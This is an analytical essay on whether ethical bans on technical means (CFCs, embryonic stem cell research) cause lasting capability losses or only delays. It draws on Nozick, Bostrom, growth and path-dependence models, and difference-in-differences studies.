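# Ethical side-constraints on technology: lasting capability loss or temporary detour

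## What the question asks, and how to tell a detour from a lasting loss

An ethical side-constraint on technology is a rule that forbids certain means of reaching a technical end, whatever those means would achieve. Governments, companies and research communities have adopted many rules of this kind, or close to it. Governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, and some restricted research on stem cells taken from human embryos. In artificial intelligence, researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that comes from making a system act as people intend. In each case, somebody gives up a method that might have worked. They may lose the ability for good, gain it later by another method, or end up with a version that is almost as good.

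### Side constraints and goals

The term "side-constraint" comes from political philosophy, from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick pointed out that a moral concern can enter a person's reasoning either as part of the goal or as a limit on which acts are open to them. Someone who makes respect for rights part of the goal tries to keep the total number of violations low, and will violate a right himself if that prevents more violations elsewhere. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights", and his example is a man who punishes an innocent person to calm a murderous mob. Someone who treats rights as a limit first rules out every act that violates them, then chooses whichever remaining act best serves the goal.

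Let G(a) be how far an act a advances the goal and V(a) how much it violates the constraint. A person who weighs the two chooses the act with the highest G(a) − wV(a), where w is the weight given to violations. However large w is, a large enough gain will outweigh a violation. A person under a side constraint chooses the act with the highest G(a) among those for which V(a) is zero, so no gain can outweigh a violation. Nozick noted that one could imitate the constraint by giving one's own violations infinite weight, but dismissed this as a gimmick.

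In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, a side-constraint against killing means that A may not kill B even if killing B is the only way to stop W from killing three other people. Critics find it paradoxical to care so much about killing and yet permit more of it. Nozick answered that people are separate, each with one life, and that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss.

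In the case of technology, the formula defines the loss from a side constraint as the difference between the best act overall and the best permitted act, so the loss depends entirely on what else is available. If the best act was permitted anyway, the loss is zero. A constraint can reduce people's capability only if it is binding, meaning that it rules out the option they would otherwise have chosen.

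Few real rules about technology are as strict as Nozick's model. He also described a looser kind of constraint, like lending a tool on condition that the borrower not use it in a certain way unless the gain exceeds a stated amount. In a footnote he declined to say whether rights are absolute or give way to avert "catastrophic moral horror". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), a chapter in a later collection on his book, objects that his argument slides from constraints that hold "to some extent" to constraints that hold "entirely". A legal phase-out with exemptions for essential uses is like the condition on the borrowed tool, and so is a limit on public funding that leaves private money free. Both may have a moral motive, but they leave part of the forbidden way open, and legislators may well have weighed the likely losses before they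 voted. So a phase-out that caused little loss is only weak evidence about how much an absolute ban would have caused.

### Routes, capabilities and the missing comparison

A route is a particular technical way of reaching an end, such as deriving stem cells from embryos. A capability is people's ability to achieve an end, including how well and at what cost they can do it. Being able to obtain cells that can grow into any tissue of the body is a capability, and there may be several routes to it.

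The boldest claim that refusals are only detours, Bostrom's (2009) "Technological Completion Conjecture", rests on this distinction. *The Future of Humanity* proposes that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, neglecting a route does not matter in the end, because either an indirect route leads to the same place or general progress makes the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop however long people tried, or it might have only one route, which nobody ever takes. A strict and universal ethical refusal would be an example of the second. The conjecture also sets no date, so a delay of three centuries would be consistent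 with it.

The quantity to measure is the capability gap, which is the difference at a given time between what is possible with the constraint and what would have been possible without it. What would have been possible has to be estimated, because that history did not happen. Economic historians know how hard this is from trying to work out what the United States would have lacked without railroads, though nobody refused the railroads on ethical grounds.

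In 1964 the economist Robert Fogel calculated what it would have cost the United States of 1890 to move its goods by river, canal and wagon, without railroads. He counted higher freight bills and the value of farmland too far from water to be worth working, and put the loss at 2.7% of national output. Davis, an economic historian who reviewed Fogel's book decades later, reports that the larger part of this loss, from transport within regions, fell from 2.1% to about 1% when Fogel assumed the country would have built more canals and better roads.

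Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, reached a much larger figure. They found that manufacturers in many counties used less labour, material and capital than would have been worthwhile, for reasons such as high markups and difficulty in borrowing. The railroads led these manufacturers to expand, and each extra dollar of inputs produced more than a dollar of output. Without the railroads, the country would have lost that expansion too, a further 5.5% on top of Fogel's 2.7%. If we also assume that fewer immigrants would have come, the loss of productivity is 27%. Extra canals would have recovered only a small share. They used census data on the same economy in the same year as Fogel, and most of the gap between 2.7% and 27% comes from what they assumed would have adjusted. Their result also shows that adding up the price of substitutes, the natural way to estimate the cost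 of refusing a technology, leaves out whatever people would have built on top of the technology.

### Four shapes of the gap

A gap can behave in four ways over time.

- It closes. People find a substitute or a new route, and after some years they can do everything they could have done otherwise.
- It remains a fixed delay. Each level of capability arrives, but always the same number of years late.
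- It remains a fixed shortfall. The substitute is worse by a constant amount or proportion and stays so.
- It widens, because the constraint has lowered the rate of improvement itself.

A detour, then, is a refusal after which the gap closes, and a lasting penalty is one after which it stays open or grows.

The philosopher Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, describes these shapes as changes to a curve. His curve traces the value of humanity's condition at each moment, but the same changes can apply to any curve that rises over time, such as the performance of a refrigerant. A delay shifts the curve to the right. A slow-down stretches it horizontally, and Ord notes that a choice not to pursue some new development can have this effect. A loss moves the curve down by a fixed amount, and a diminution shrinks it by a fixed proportion. Any of these effects can also fade, in which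 case the old and new curves meet again. Economists similarly distinguish a level effect, which moves output up or down once, from a growth effect, which changes how fast output grows from then on. The OBR, the UK's fiscal watchdog, defines the two terms this way in *The fiscal mix and output*.

Researchers have classified other kinds of setback by how the loss changes over time. Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, set out four hypotheses about a country's income after a disaster. It might grow faster at once because rebuilding stimulates the economy, dip and then end up higher as modern equipment replaces old, dip and return to trend, or never recover. They compared countries' growth before and after tropical cyclones between 1950 and 2008 and found no recovery within twenty years. A severe cyclone, at the 90th percentile,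 left income per head 7.4% lower two decades later. Recessions often have lasting effects too. Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers (2015), in *Inflation and Activity*, examined 122 of them in 23 countries. According to a summary by the think tank Bruegel (2015), about two-thirds were followed by output below the earlier trend, and in about half of those cases growth was also lower, so the gap kept widening.

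This evidence shows that a system pushed off its path does not necessarily return to it. But it does not give a rate for ethical refusals, because a cyclone destroys buildings and machines, whereas a refusal leaves the money and the researchers in place to work on something else.

### A three-year delay, worked through

Suppose a capability starts at 100 and grows by 10% a year. A constraint stops all progress for three years while researchers look for another route, and then growth resumes at the old rate. From then on, the capability is always 1/1.1³, or about 75%, of what it would have been without the constraint. The absolute gap keeps growing, because it is about 25% of a growing number.

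Now suppose the same technology has a ceiling of 200, and each year's work closes a tenth of the remaining distance to it. Progress in the first year is still 10 points, and the constraint again delays the work by three years.

| Years after the refusal | Gap, no ceiling | Constrained path as share of the other | Gap, ceiling at 200 | Constrained path as share of the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
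| 3 | 33.1 | 75% | 27.1 | 79% |
| 10 | 64.5 | 75% | 13.0 | 92% |
| 20 | 167.3 | 75% | 4.5 | 98% |
| 30 | 433.9 | 75% | 1.6 | 99% |

If the technology has a ceiling, the loss from a three-year delay nearly disappears within a generation. If it has no ceiling, the loss is lasting, and it stays constant as a ratio but grows as a difference. In both cases, the constrained path reaches every level exactly three years late. So calling a setback "temporary" has no definite meaning until one says whether the technology has a ceiling and which units measure the loss. The units also affect how large a loss seems. Fogel's finding, as Davis restates it, was that without railroads Americans would have reached the income of 1 January 1890 by 31 March 1890. Three months sounds like much less than a percentage of everything a nation produces. Hsiang and Jina likewise translate their 7.4% into 3.7 years of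 average development undone.

Where there is no ceiling, the constrained path can close the gap only by growing faster than the other for a while, at about 13.2% a year for ten years in this example. That faster growth needs a source, such as a substitute that turns out to be better than the original or the chance to copy from people who never stopped.

### Whose capability, which capability, and for how long

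The lost capability may be the abstainer's own or the world's. If one country closes a line of research and others continue, the world may lose almost nothing. The country may fall behind, or it may lose little because it can later buy the results from abroad. Ord points out that making a discovery now is only a temporary gain if someone else would have made it later anyway. Likewise, researchers who decline to make a discovery that others will make ten years later set the world back ten years at most. Whose loss is counted matters even more in the railroad estimates. In the scenario that yields the 27% loss in national output, Hornbeck and Rotemberg hold each worker's welfare constant and let the population shrink instead, so by construction no worker is worse off.

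The answer also depends on whether one asks about the exact product or the purpose it served. A solvent may have no equal, even though another process cleans the same parts just as well. Someone who counts products will find lasting losses almost everywhere, since substitutes are rarely identical. But if the purpose is defined broadly enough (keeping food cold, treating disease), nearly every refusal counts as a detour. The sensible level is the one at which users would notice a difference in what they can do or what they pay. That can differ between users of the same product, so a substitute that serves most of them well may be useless to a few.

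The period of evaluation also matters when comparing the three-year stop with a milder constraint that cuts growth from 10% a year to 9%. After three years, the stopped technology is at 75% of its potential and the slowed one at 97%. After thirty years they are almost level, at 75% and 76%. After sixty, the stopped one is still at 75%, but the slowed one has dropped to 58%. Someone evaluating them after five years would wrongly conclude that the stop does more damage in the long run. Slow losses are also hard to see. Hsiang and Jina observe that the damage from a cyclone builds up through slightly lower growth over fifteen years, so a casual observer would find nothing remarkable in the country's income figures. A refusal that slightly slows a field would be even harder to detect, because no event like a storm marks when the loss began.

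### Objections to a means and objections to an end

The discussion so far assumes that closing the gap is good, and many objectors would agree. Someone who opposes destroying embryos but not curing disease will welcome cells from another source that do the same work. They objected only to the means, so the alternative fully resolves their objection.

Other people object to the end rather than the means. Someone who thinks that nobody should have a weapon that spreads disease gains nothing from a ban on one laboratory method if a permitted method yields the same weapon. This person wants the rule to create a capability gap, so the rule fails if there is a detour. The rule can still take Nozick's form, as a ban on every act that leads to the weapon, but it then has to cover routes that nobody has thought of yet.

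Campaigns against a technology often combine both kinds of objection. Opponents of human cloning, for example, include people who object to the loss of embryos and people who object to copying a person at all. A technique that lost no embryos would resolve the first group's objection and make the second group's more urgent. If Bostrom is right that every important capability eventually arrives by one route or another, people who object only to a means can wait for a different one, while people who object to the capability itself can at best delay it.

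## What economic theory predicts when a route is closed

The simplest economic model treats ruling out a means as removing options from a list. The best remaining option cannot be better than the best option on the full list, so a refusal can never improve the best achievable result. It leaves that result unchanged if the best option is still available.

This argument assumes a single decision-maker who knows every option and chooses the best one. It can fail among rivals, because giving up an option may change what the others do. It can also fail if people were choosing badly before they gave up the option, since their results can then improve even though the best result available to them has not.

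### The price of a tighter limit

Many rules limit the amount of something without banning it. Economists measure the burden of such a limit by its shadow price, the rate at which the best achievable result rises as the limit is loosened. If V(c) is the best result when people may use at most c units of a restricted material, the shadow price is the slope dV/dc.

Suppose a laboratory that uses x units of the material produces 10x − x²/2. Left alone, it uses 10 units and produces 50.

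| Limit on the material | Best output | Loss | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 units | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 units | 48 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 units | 32 | 18 | 6 |
| none allowed | 0 | 50 | 10 |

The laboratory loses only 0.5 in value when it goes from ten units to nine, because it gives up its least valuable use. It loses 9.5 when it goes from one unit to none. Multiplying the first loss by ten gives an estimate of 5 for a total ban, but the actual loss is 50. This is another reason to be careful about judging absolute bans by phase-outs that left exemptions.

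A person under one of Nozick's side constraints ignores the shadow price, since no price would change their mind. But it still matters to inventors, because it measures what users would pay for a little more of the forbidden thing, and so roughly what they would pay for a substitute.

### Counting the routes

When a rule completely closes the best route to a capability, the loss is the difference in value between that route and the next best. The expected loss depends on the number of routes. Suppose there are n routes, and the value of each is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. On average, the n values divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 equal pieces. The highest value is one piece below the top, so its expected value is n/(n+1). The second highest has an expected value of (n−1)/(n+1), so the expected loss is 1/(n+1).

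The expected result drops from 0.91 to 0.82 with ten routes, and from 0.67 to 0.33 with two. These are averages, and luck matters a good deal when there are few routes. The chance that the best route beats the next by more than 0.2 is 0.8ⁿ, or 11% with ten routes and 64% with two.

The calculation assumes that the refusal closes the best route. If objectors chose their target without regard to technical merit, they would close the best of n routes with probability 1/n, and the expected loss would fall to 1/(n(n+1)), which is about 0.17 with two routes and less than 0.01 with ten. Real refusals are probably closer to the case where the best route is closed, since people seldom campaign against a method that nobody wants to use, though the method everybody uses today may not be the one with the most potential.

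The assumption of a ceiling at 1 matters even more. It makes good routes cluster just below 1, so the second-best is nearly as good as the best, whereas without a ceiling the best route may be far better than all the others. The table compares the uniform case with an exponential distribution, which has no ceiling but in which high values quickly become rare, and with a Pareto distribution (exponent 2), in which a few routes are worth enormously more than the rest.

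| Number of routes | Share of the expected best lost, uniform | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 34% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 19% | 50% |

In the Pareto case, closing the best route halves the expected result even when there are a hundred routes. Inventions earn very uneven amounts of money, which might suggest that the right-hand column applies. But those figures compare inventions with quite different purposes, and routes to the same end probably differ less.

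Routes are also rarely independent. Several may need the same material, instrument or step, and a rule against that shared part closes all of them. If eight of ten routes in the uniform case need the forbidden part, two remain and the expected value of the best one is 0.67. If nine need it, the expected value falls to 0.5, and if all ten do, no route is left. The wording of a rule can therefore matter more than the number of routes, because banning an ingredient may close similar routes that banning a single procedure would leave open.

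Refusing a route sacrifices less value when the routes resemble each other, as long as what they share stays legal. If half of each route's value comes from something common to all of them and half is its own, the expected gap between the best of ten routes and the second best is about 0.045, compared with 0.09 if they share nothing.

### Time to adjust

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed list of permitted options. In practice the list grows over time, because people can change more things in a year than in a week. The economist Paul Samuelson made this into a theorem in 1947 and named it the Le Chatelier principle, after a chemist's rule about systems in equilibrium. It holds that people respond more strongly to a change the longer they have to adjust.

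Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, prove a very general version of the principle. A person starts at x₀, the best choice under the old conditions. When conditions change to θ, a new choice x brings a benefit F(x, θ) but costs C(x − x₀) to reach. In the short run, the person maximises F − C. In the long run, adjustment is free and the person maximises F alone. The theorem places the short-run choice between the old choice and the long-run one. It assumes little about costs, just that reducing any part of the adjustment never raises the total cost. Costs can therefore come in lumps, and some changes can be impossible at first. It assumes more about the benefit, namely that the different parts of the choice reinforce one another and that the change in conditions makes higher choices more attractive.

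The theorem is about how much people adjust, not how much they lose. The result about losses again follows from the list argument. A factory that loses its cleaning solvent can at first only scrub the parts by hand. Within a year it can install washers that use water, and within five it can redesign the parts so that they need no cleaning. It could still scrub by hand in year five if that were best. Since the long-run list includes every short-run option, the loss can only stay the same or shrink over time.

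However, adjustment may be slower than it should be. Dekel and colleagues also compare one far-sighted decision-maker with a succession of people who each care only about their own period. Both adjust in the same direction, but the succession may adjust more slowly. For example, a manager who expects to leave in two years has little reason to start a five-year redesign.

A more serious limit is that the theory holds technology constant. It assumes that the solvent process would not have improved while the factory catches up. If engineers would have kept improving that process, the gap could widen even while the factory adjusts as well as it can. The outcome then depends on what happens to research.

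### Where research goes

The usual starting point is John Hicks's remark in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention", particularly invention that saves on whatever has become expensive. Economists call this induced innovation. The historian John Habakkuk later used this idea to explain why American manufacturers, who paid high wages because land was plentiful and workers scarce, put so much effort into labour-saving machines. Critics replied that he had neglected the high interest rates that made machines expensive too.

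A well-known objection to Hicks's reasoning is that a higher wage gives firms no particular reason to direct research towards saving labour. A firm wants to cut its total costs, and a dollar saved on cheap materials is worth as much as a dollar saved on expensive labour. The objection doesn't apply to a ban, at least where everybody obeys it. Improving a process that nobody may use earns nothing, so firms can profit only from research on something else.

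Evidence on energy prices supports Hicks in the milder case where an input becomes more expensive but stays legal. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) cites work on air conditioners, which found that innovation made them cheaper to buy while energy prices were stable and more efficient after oil prices rose. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) quotes estimates by the economist David Popp that a 10% rise in energy prices increases energy-saving patents by about 0.6% in the short run and 3.5% in the long run. Even the long-run response is modest. These estimates come from ordinary price changes, so they are a poor guide to what happens when an input disappears. They also count patents, and a patented substitute may not work well.

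### Close substitutes and poor ones

Acemoglu and colleagues built a model of a whole economy in which researchers choose what to improve. The economy makes one final product from a "dirty" input that harms the environment and a "clean" one. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, ε. If the clean input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the dirty one, producers increase the ratio of clean to dirty input they use by ε percent. The inputs are substitutes if ε is above 1 and complements, like a car and its fuel, if it is below 1.

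In each period, a fixed number of scientists decide which sector to work in. Each success improves an existing machine by a set proportion, so new work builds on old. The scientists compare expected profits, and the ratio of clean to dirty profits is

(η_c/η_d) × (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d),

where η is the chance of success in a sector, p the price of its input, L the number of workers there, A the average quality of its machines, and α roughly the share of income that goes to machines. The price term attracts scientists to the backward sector, because its output is scarce and fetches more. The terms for workers and quality attract them to the advanced sector, which has a bigger market and better machines to build on. If the inputs are substitutes, the advanced sector wins. Dirty technology starts ahead, so every scientist works on it, and it moves further ahead. Without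 intervention, clean technology never improves and pollution eventually destroys the environment.

A subsidy for clean research can break the pattern. After enough years, clean machines are so far ahead that scientists keep working on them for profit, and the government can end the subsidy. Whether this averts the disaster depends on ε.

- If ε is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 with the authors' value for α, dirty production stops growing in the long run. A temporary subsidy is enough, provided the environment was in good condition to begin with.
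- If ε lies between 1 and 1.5, dirty production keeps growing although nobody improves dirty machines, because the dirty input becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. With ε at 1.2 and clean technology improving by 2% a year, it grows by about 0.4% a year. Only permanent regulation prevents the disaster.
- If ε is below 1, the economy cannot grow without more of the dirty input, and the only way to avoid disaster is to stop growth.

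If a forbidden route has close substitutes, the ethical constraint eventually stops binding, because hardly anyone would take that route even if it were open. If the substitutes are poorer, people will always be tempted to take it, so the rule must be permanent. Banning one of two complements outright would be far worse than the tax or subsidy in the model, because the production formula gives zero output when either input is missing.

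A temporary intervention can still cause a lasting loss. Suppose clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes, research is equally productive in both sectors, and clean machines start at half the quality of dirty ones. After the switch to clean technology, output depends almost entirely on clean machines, which improve by 2% a year. Without the switch, it would have depended on dirty machines, improving at the same rate from twice the level. Setting aside the environmental damage the policy is meant to prevent, the economy ends up with half the output it would otherwise have had and stays 35 years behind. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that society need not sacrifice much long-run growth, if any. That is true of the growth rate, but in their equations output reaches any given level a fixed number of years later than it would have without the switch.

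The gap closes if research on the clean input is more productive, or if what scientists learned about dirty machines helps them improve clean ones. The basic model excludes such spillovers on the grounds that better fossil-fuel technology does little for renewable energy. The gap can also close when the dirty input uses up a limited resource, because researchers turn to clean technology anyway as the resource becomes more expensive to extract. A refusal then only makes the change happen sooner, and those who switched early may end up ahead because they have been improving the clean technology for longer.

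Even with close substitutes, the transition can take a long time. In the paper's numerical example, the clean sector supplies 90% of inputs within 30 years if ε is 10, but needs over 100 years if ε is 3. The paper does not estimate the true value, and argues only that it should be high for fuels once people can transport and store clean energy efficiently. With ε at 3 and growth of 2% a year, its formula implies that an economy whose dirty machines are twice as good as its clean ones needs 15 years after the switch to achieve the growth it would otherwise have had in five. If the dirty machines are four times as good, it needs 25 years. A society that will refuse a route therefore loses less by refusing early, before the route has built up a lead.

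All of this assumes that the whole economy changes course. In the working-paper version of the article, Acemoglu and colleagues add a second country and find that regulation in the richer North alone may be enough to avoid a global disaster, again if the inputs are close enough substitutes.

### Can a restriction pay for itself?

In the 1990s, the business economist Michael Porter argued that environmental rules can make companies more competitive. Economists now distinguish a weak version of his hypothesis, that regulation leads firms to innovate in the area it regulates, from a strong version, that these innovations save or earn firms more than they spend on compliance, leaving them better off than without the rule. Dugoua, who found that patents on CFC substitutes rose after governments agreed to phase out CFCs, notes that Porter's hypothesis goes further than induced innovation, which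 has to recover only part of the compliance cost.

The strong version of Porter's hypothesis conflicts with the list argument, because a firm could have made any available profitable improvement without being forced. Porter's defenders answer that real firms overlook such improvements because managers have limited attention and avoid risky projects that may not pay off during their tenure. Even without such oversights, each firm does less research than would be best for all of them together, because its competitors learn from its inventions. A rule that pushes them all to do more could leave the industry better off. These are good reasons to think the strong version is sometimes true, but they give no reason to expect it of an ethical refusal in particular, which people adopt because they object to a method, not because they have spotted unexploited profits.

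The weak version is much easier to believe, but it doesn't show that a rule increases the total amount of invention. Skilled researchers are scarce, and those who work on a substitute would otherwise have worked on something else. If a rule leads to 100 patents on substitutes and prevents 100 equally valuable patents elsewhere, the weak version is true, but society has gained no extra inventions. Someone who counts only the patents on substitutes will miss the patents lost elsewhere.

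How much is lost when a route is closed depends on which fields the researchers developing the substitute come from. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the number of scientists is fixed, and everyone who joins clean research leaves dirty research. Little is lost by this move after a ban, because improvements to a forbidden process have no use. More is lost if the substitute is harder to develop than the original was, because it then also requires researchers from unrelated fields.

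In another version of the model, researchers can make the dirty machines pollute less but cannot replace them. This work takes time away from making machines more productive. The subsidy must then be permanent, and it lowers the long-run growth rate, so the gap keeps widening. On this account, a constraint may delay people by some years if they meet it with a new route, but it can slow them permanently if they meet it by continually repairing the old one.

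### Head starts and dead ends

The dirty sector's lead is an example of path dependence, which Paul David and Brian Arthur brought to economists' attention in the 1980s. David's example was the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the layout that most typists knew. David argued that this kept a worse design in use, but other economists later disputed the typing tests behind that claim. The keyboard is therefore better evidence that an early lead can sustain itself than that the worse design won.

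Arthur showed how chance can decide such a contest. In a version of his model with invented numbers, users arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them get a value of 10 from A and 7 from B, and the other half the reverse. Each technology also becomes 0.1 more valuable for every user it already has. While the two are nearly level, people choose the one they prefer. But once A is more than 30 users ahead, its advantage from having more users exceeds 3, and every later user chooses A, even those who prefer B. If users arrive in random order, one technology will eventually get this far ahead, on average after just under a thousand users, and it may be the one that would have been worse in the long run.

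When people refuse the leading technology, they lose the benefit of what they have learned from using it. Suppose unit cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. The refused technology has reached 1,024 units and a substitute, equally good in principle, has reached 8. The substitute is seven doublings behind and costs 4.8 times as much. If it now takes over the whole market of 1,000 units a year, after one year it costs 25% more than the refused technology would have, and after ten years 3% more. If instead it has to start small, and its cumulative output grows only at the same percentage rate as the other's would have, the 4.8-fold cost gap remains. Catching up therefore depends on taking over the market, which is more likely when everybody refuses the old technology than when one company does.

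Sometimes, however, the leading technology is the worse one in the long run. Suppose that in the model of clean and dirty research, clean machines start at half the quality of dirty ones but improve by 3% a year when scientists work on them, against 2% for dirty machines. With ε at 3, each scientist still earns more by working on dirty machines, so nobody switches. If a policy moves them, after about 71 years clean technology overtakes the level dirty technology would have reached by then, and the gap keeps growing. The list argument still holds, because the best path was to switch and that path was available all along. Scientists didn't take it because each considered only his own profit and ignored what later researchers could have built on his work.

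A refusal can thus leave people permanently behind if the refused route led because it was better, or permanently ahead, after a long wait, if it led because it started earlier. The moral objection is not evidence either way, since a method can be both wrong and technically excellent. If a refusal displaces an inferior established technology, that is best regarded as luck.

### If research never stops

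Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is the most extreme form of the optimistic part of this theory. It holds that all possible "important basic capabilities" will arrive if development efforts "do not effectively cease". This covers only the ability to do something important, by whatever means. Bostrom also suggests a milder version, that most such capabilities will arrive in the long run if development continues on a broad front. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, leaves out the words "important basic" and extends the claim to every technological capability that physics allows. Under that version, even a minor ability that had been refused would have to arrive one day.

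Bostrom pictures the possible capabilities as a box and research effort as sand poured into it. Where people pour the sand determines which corner fills first, but the whole box eventually fills. This assumes the box has a finite volume, which is the same as assuming a ceiling on a technology. Under that assumption, a three-year delay nearly vanished within a generation. If each discovery makes the box larger, people who started late in one corner may not catch up.

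One ordinary refusal does not violate the condition, because research continues everywhere else. But the sand analogy fits neglect better than refusal, because nothing keeps research out of a neglected area, whereas a refusal closes some of the routes. Whether research can still reach a capability then depends on how many permitted routes there are. Suppose each route has an independent 50% chance of being forbidden. A capability with ten routes is blocked about once in a thousand times, and one with two routes is blocked a quarter of the time. If instead every route needs the same part, and that part has a 50% chance of being forbidden, the capability is blocked half the time however many routes there are.

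The conjecture can also come true because a refusal breaks down and someone takes the forbidden route. The general progress that Bostrom expects to open up neglected routes also makes forbidden ones easier to take. If the chance that someone takes a forbidden route is 1% a year, the chance that it happens at least once is 63% over a century and 95% over three. If someone does take it, the capability exists, as the conjecture predicts, but people have obtained it by the means the objectors wanted to rule out.

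## Studies that compare restricted research with unrestricted research

Nobody can work out from theory alone how much people lose when a rule bars one way of doing something. Economists have tried to measure the loss in three episodes: the phase-out of CFCs, limits on American funding for embryonic stem cell research, and the end of a programme that brought Mexican farm workers to the United States. In each, the rule affected some people and spared others who had been doing similar work. What the unaffected group did afterwards gives an estimate of what the affected group would have done without the rule.

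### How the comparisons work

The most common method in these studies is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the growth of an unrestricted field from the growth of a restricted one. Suppose two fields each produce 100 papers a year. The government restricts the first, and five years later it produces 130 papers a year while the other produces 180. Subtracting the unrestricted field's growth (80) from the restricted field's (30) gives an estimated loss of 50 papers a year. A study of the restricted field alone would miss this loss because the field still grew.

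This estimate is correct only if the two fields would have grown by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can check whether they did so before the rule, but not whether they would have continued to. The rule must also not affect the comparison field. Suppose each field produces 100 papers a year, and the rule causes scientists who together write 20 of them to move from the restricted field to the comparison field. The counts become 80 and 120, so the method gives a loss of 40 papers, although the restricted field lost only 20 and science as a whole lost none.

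Synthetic control suits cases where a rule affects a single unit, such as one state. The researcher compares that unit with a weighted average of unaffected units, choosing the weights so that the average closely follows the affected unit in the years before the rule. For example, a blend of 60% of one state and 40% of another may match California's earlier record better than either does alone. To judge whether a gap between the unit and the average after the rule could be chance, the researcher repeats the exercise for each unaffected unit, as if the rule had applied there. If hardly any of these tests produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

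### Research on CFC substitutes

Dugoua used both methods in her study of CFC substitutes, published in final form in 2025. She searched US patents and scientific articles for the names of 14 chemicals that experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. For comparison, she used hazardous air pollutants, which are industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that have similar uses but no connection with the ozone layer. From 171 of these, she selected the 28 whose trend was most similar to that of the CFC substitutes before 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs.

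Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents and 2.2 articles a year. Afterwards, these counts rose by about 21 patents and 13 articles a year relative to the comparison chemicals, or by almost 400% and more than 500%. The synthetic control method gave smaller increases of about 135% and 180%.

Part of the difference comes from double counting. About 40% of the patents mention more than one chemical, and the first method counts such a patent once for each substitute it mentions. For synthetic control, Dugoua counted every patent once. The average patent in her data mentions 1.8 substitutes, so the 294 extra mentions a year from the first method correspond to roughly 160 patents, still nearly twice the 84 from synthetic control. The choice of comparison chemicals probably accounts for much of the rest. Even the smaller figures, which are safer, mean that research on the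 substitutes more than doubled.

Dugoua's monthly counts show that patent applications for CFC substitutes rose gradually over several years after September 1987, as one would expect if firms did most of the work after the treaty. Some people have suggested that the treaty deserves little credit, because manufacturers had already developed the substitutes and kept them secret. If so, the treaty would have given them a strong reason to apply for patents at once, before competitors working on the same chemicals, and applications would have shot up in the first months. Several firms had started such research in the late 1970s, but said they had given it up when they found that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs.

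This does not rule out a smaller head start. Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and Allied, the two firms with the most patents, filed a few patents that other inventors later cited heavily. But most of the two firms' patents date from after 1989. Of the 566 firms that patented on the substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43% of the patents.

Public anger about the ozone hole could also have caused the rise in patents. To test this, Dugoua looked separately at six substitutes with only industrial uses, such as precision cleaning, that consumers never see. Patents rose sharply for almost all of these too.

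Her figures also help show whether inventors respond differently when an input is about to disappear, a question the energy-price studies left open. According to an older forecast, merely freezing CFC production at its 1980 level would have raised prices by 500% to 1,000%. With price rises of that size, a 135% increase in patents amounts to 1.4% to 2.7% for every 10% increase in price, which is within the range Popp found for ordinary changes in energy prices. The treaty's effect was large because the threatened price rise was large, and there is no sign that a phase-out spurs inventors more than a price rise of the same size.

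Not every restriction leads to research. When the United States banned CFCs in aerosol sprays in 1978, patents on the 14 substitutes stayed low. Most of these chemicals were candidates for uses other than sprays, but spray makers had little need for research anyway, because they could switch to existing pumps and roll-ons.

### Embryonic stem cells after 2001

The stem cell studies measure how far the restricted research declined. In August 2001, President Bush limited federal funding to embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, but left private and state money unrestricted. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, took 16 core papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy and counted how many later papers cited them each year. Scientists normally cite the work they build on, so citations show how a line of research continues. The study also counted citations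 to 51 core papers on RNA interference, a gene-silencing technique that also emerged in the United States in 1998 and that the policy did not affect.

Furman and colleagues then compared American with foreign output in both fields. If American output had fallen behind equally in both, the cause would have been something general, such as the growth of science in Asia. Any extra decline in stem cells could be due to the policy. By this measure, American stem cell output was 51% below expectation in 2001, 59% below in 2002–2003 and 29% below in 2004–2007, though the gap was no longer detectable by 2007. They estimated the overall shortfall at 35–40%.

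A policy announced in August 2001 is unlikely to explain the figure for that year, because a project usually takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues attribute the figure to uncertainty after the presidential election of 2000, when the new administration put stem cell grant proposals on hold. They accept that this uncertainty may have discouraged scientists more than the policy itself did in the early years. Part of the measured loss may therefore have come from not knowing what the rule would be.

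The choice of comparison also affects the result. Furman and colleagues decided against using research on adult and animal stem cells as their main comparison because scientists could easily move into it from embryonic cells, which would make the loss look larger than it was. But when they used it as a check, the loss looked smaller than in the main comparison with RNA interference, with a clear decline only in 2002–2003. Either the policy also held back research on adult and animal stem cells, since many laboratories used these as well as embryonic cells, or the comparison with RNA interference overstates the damage.

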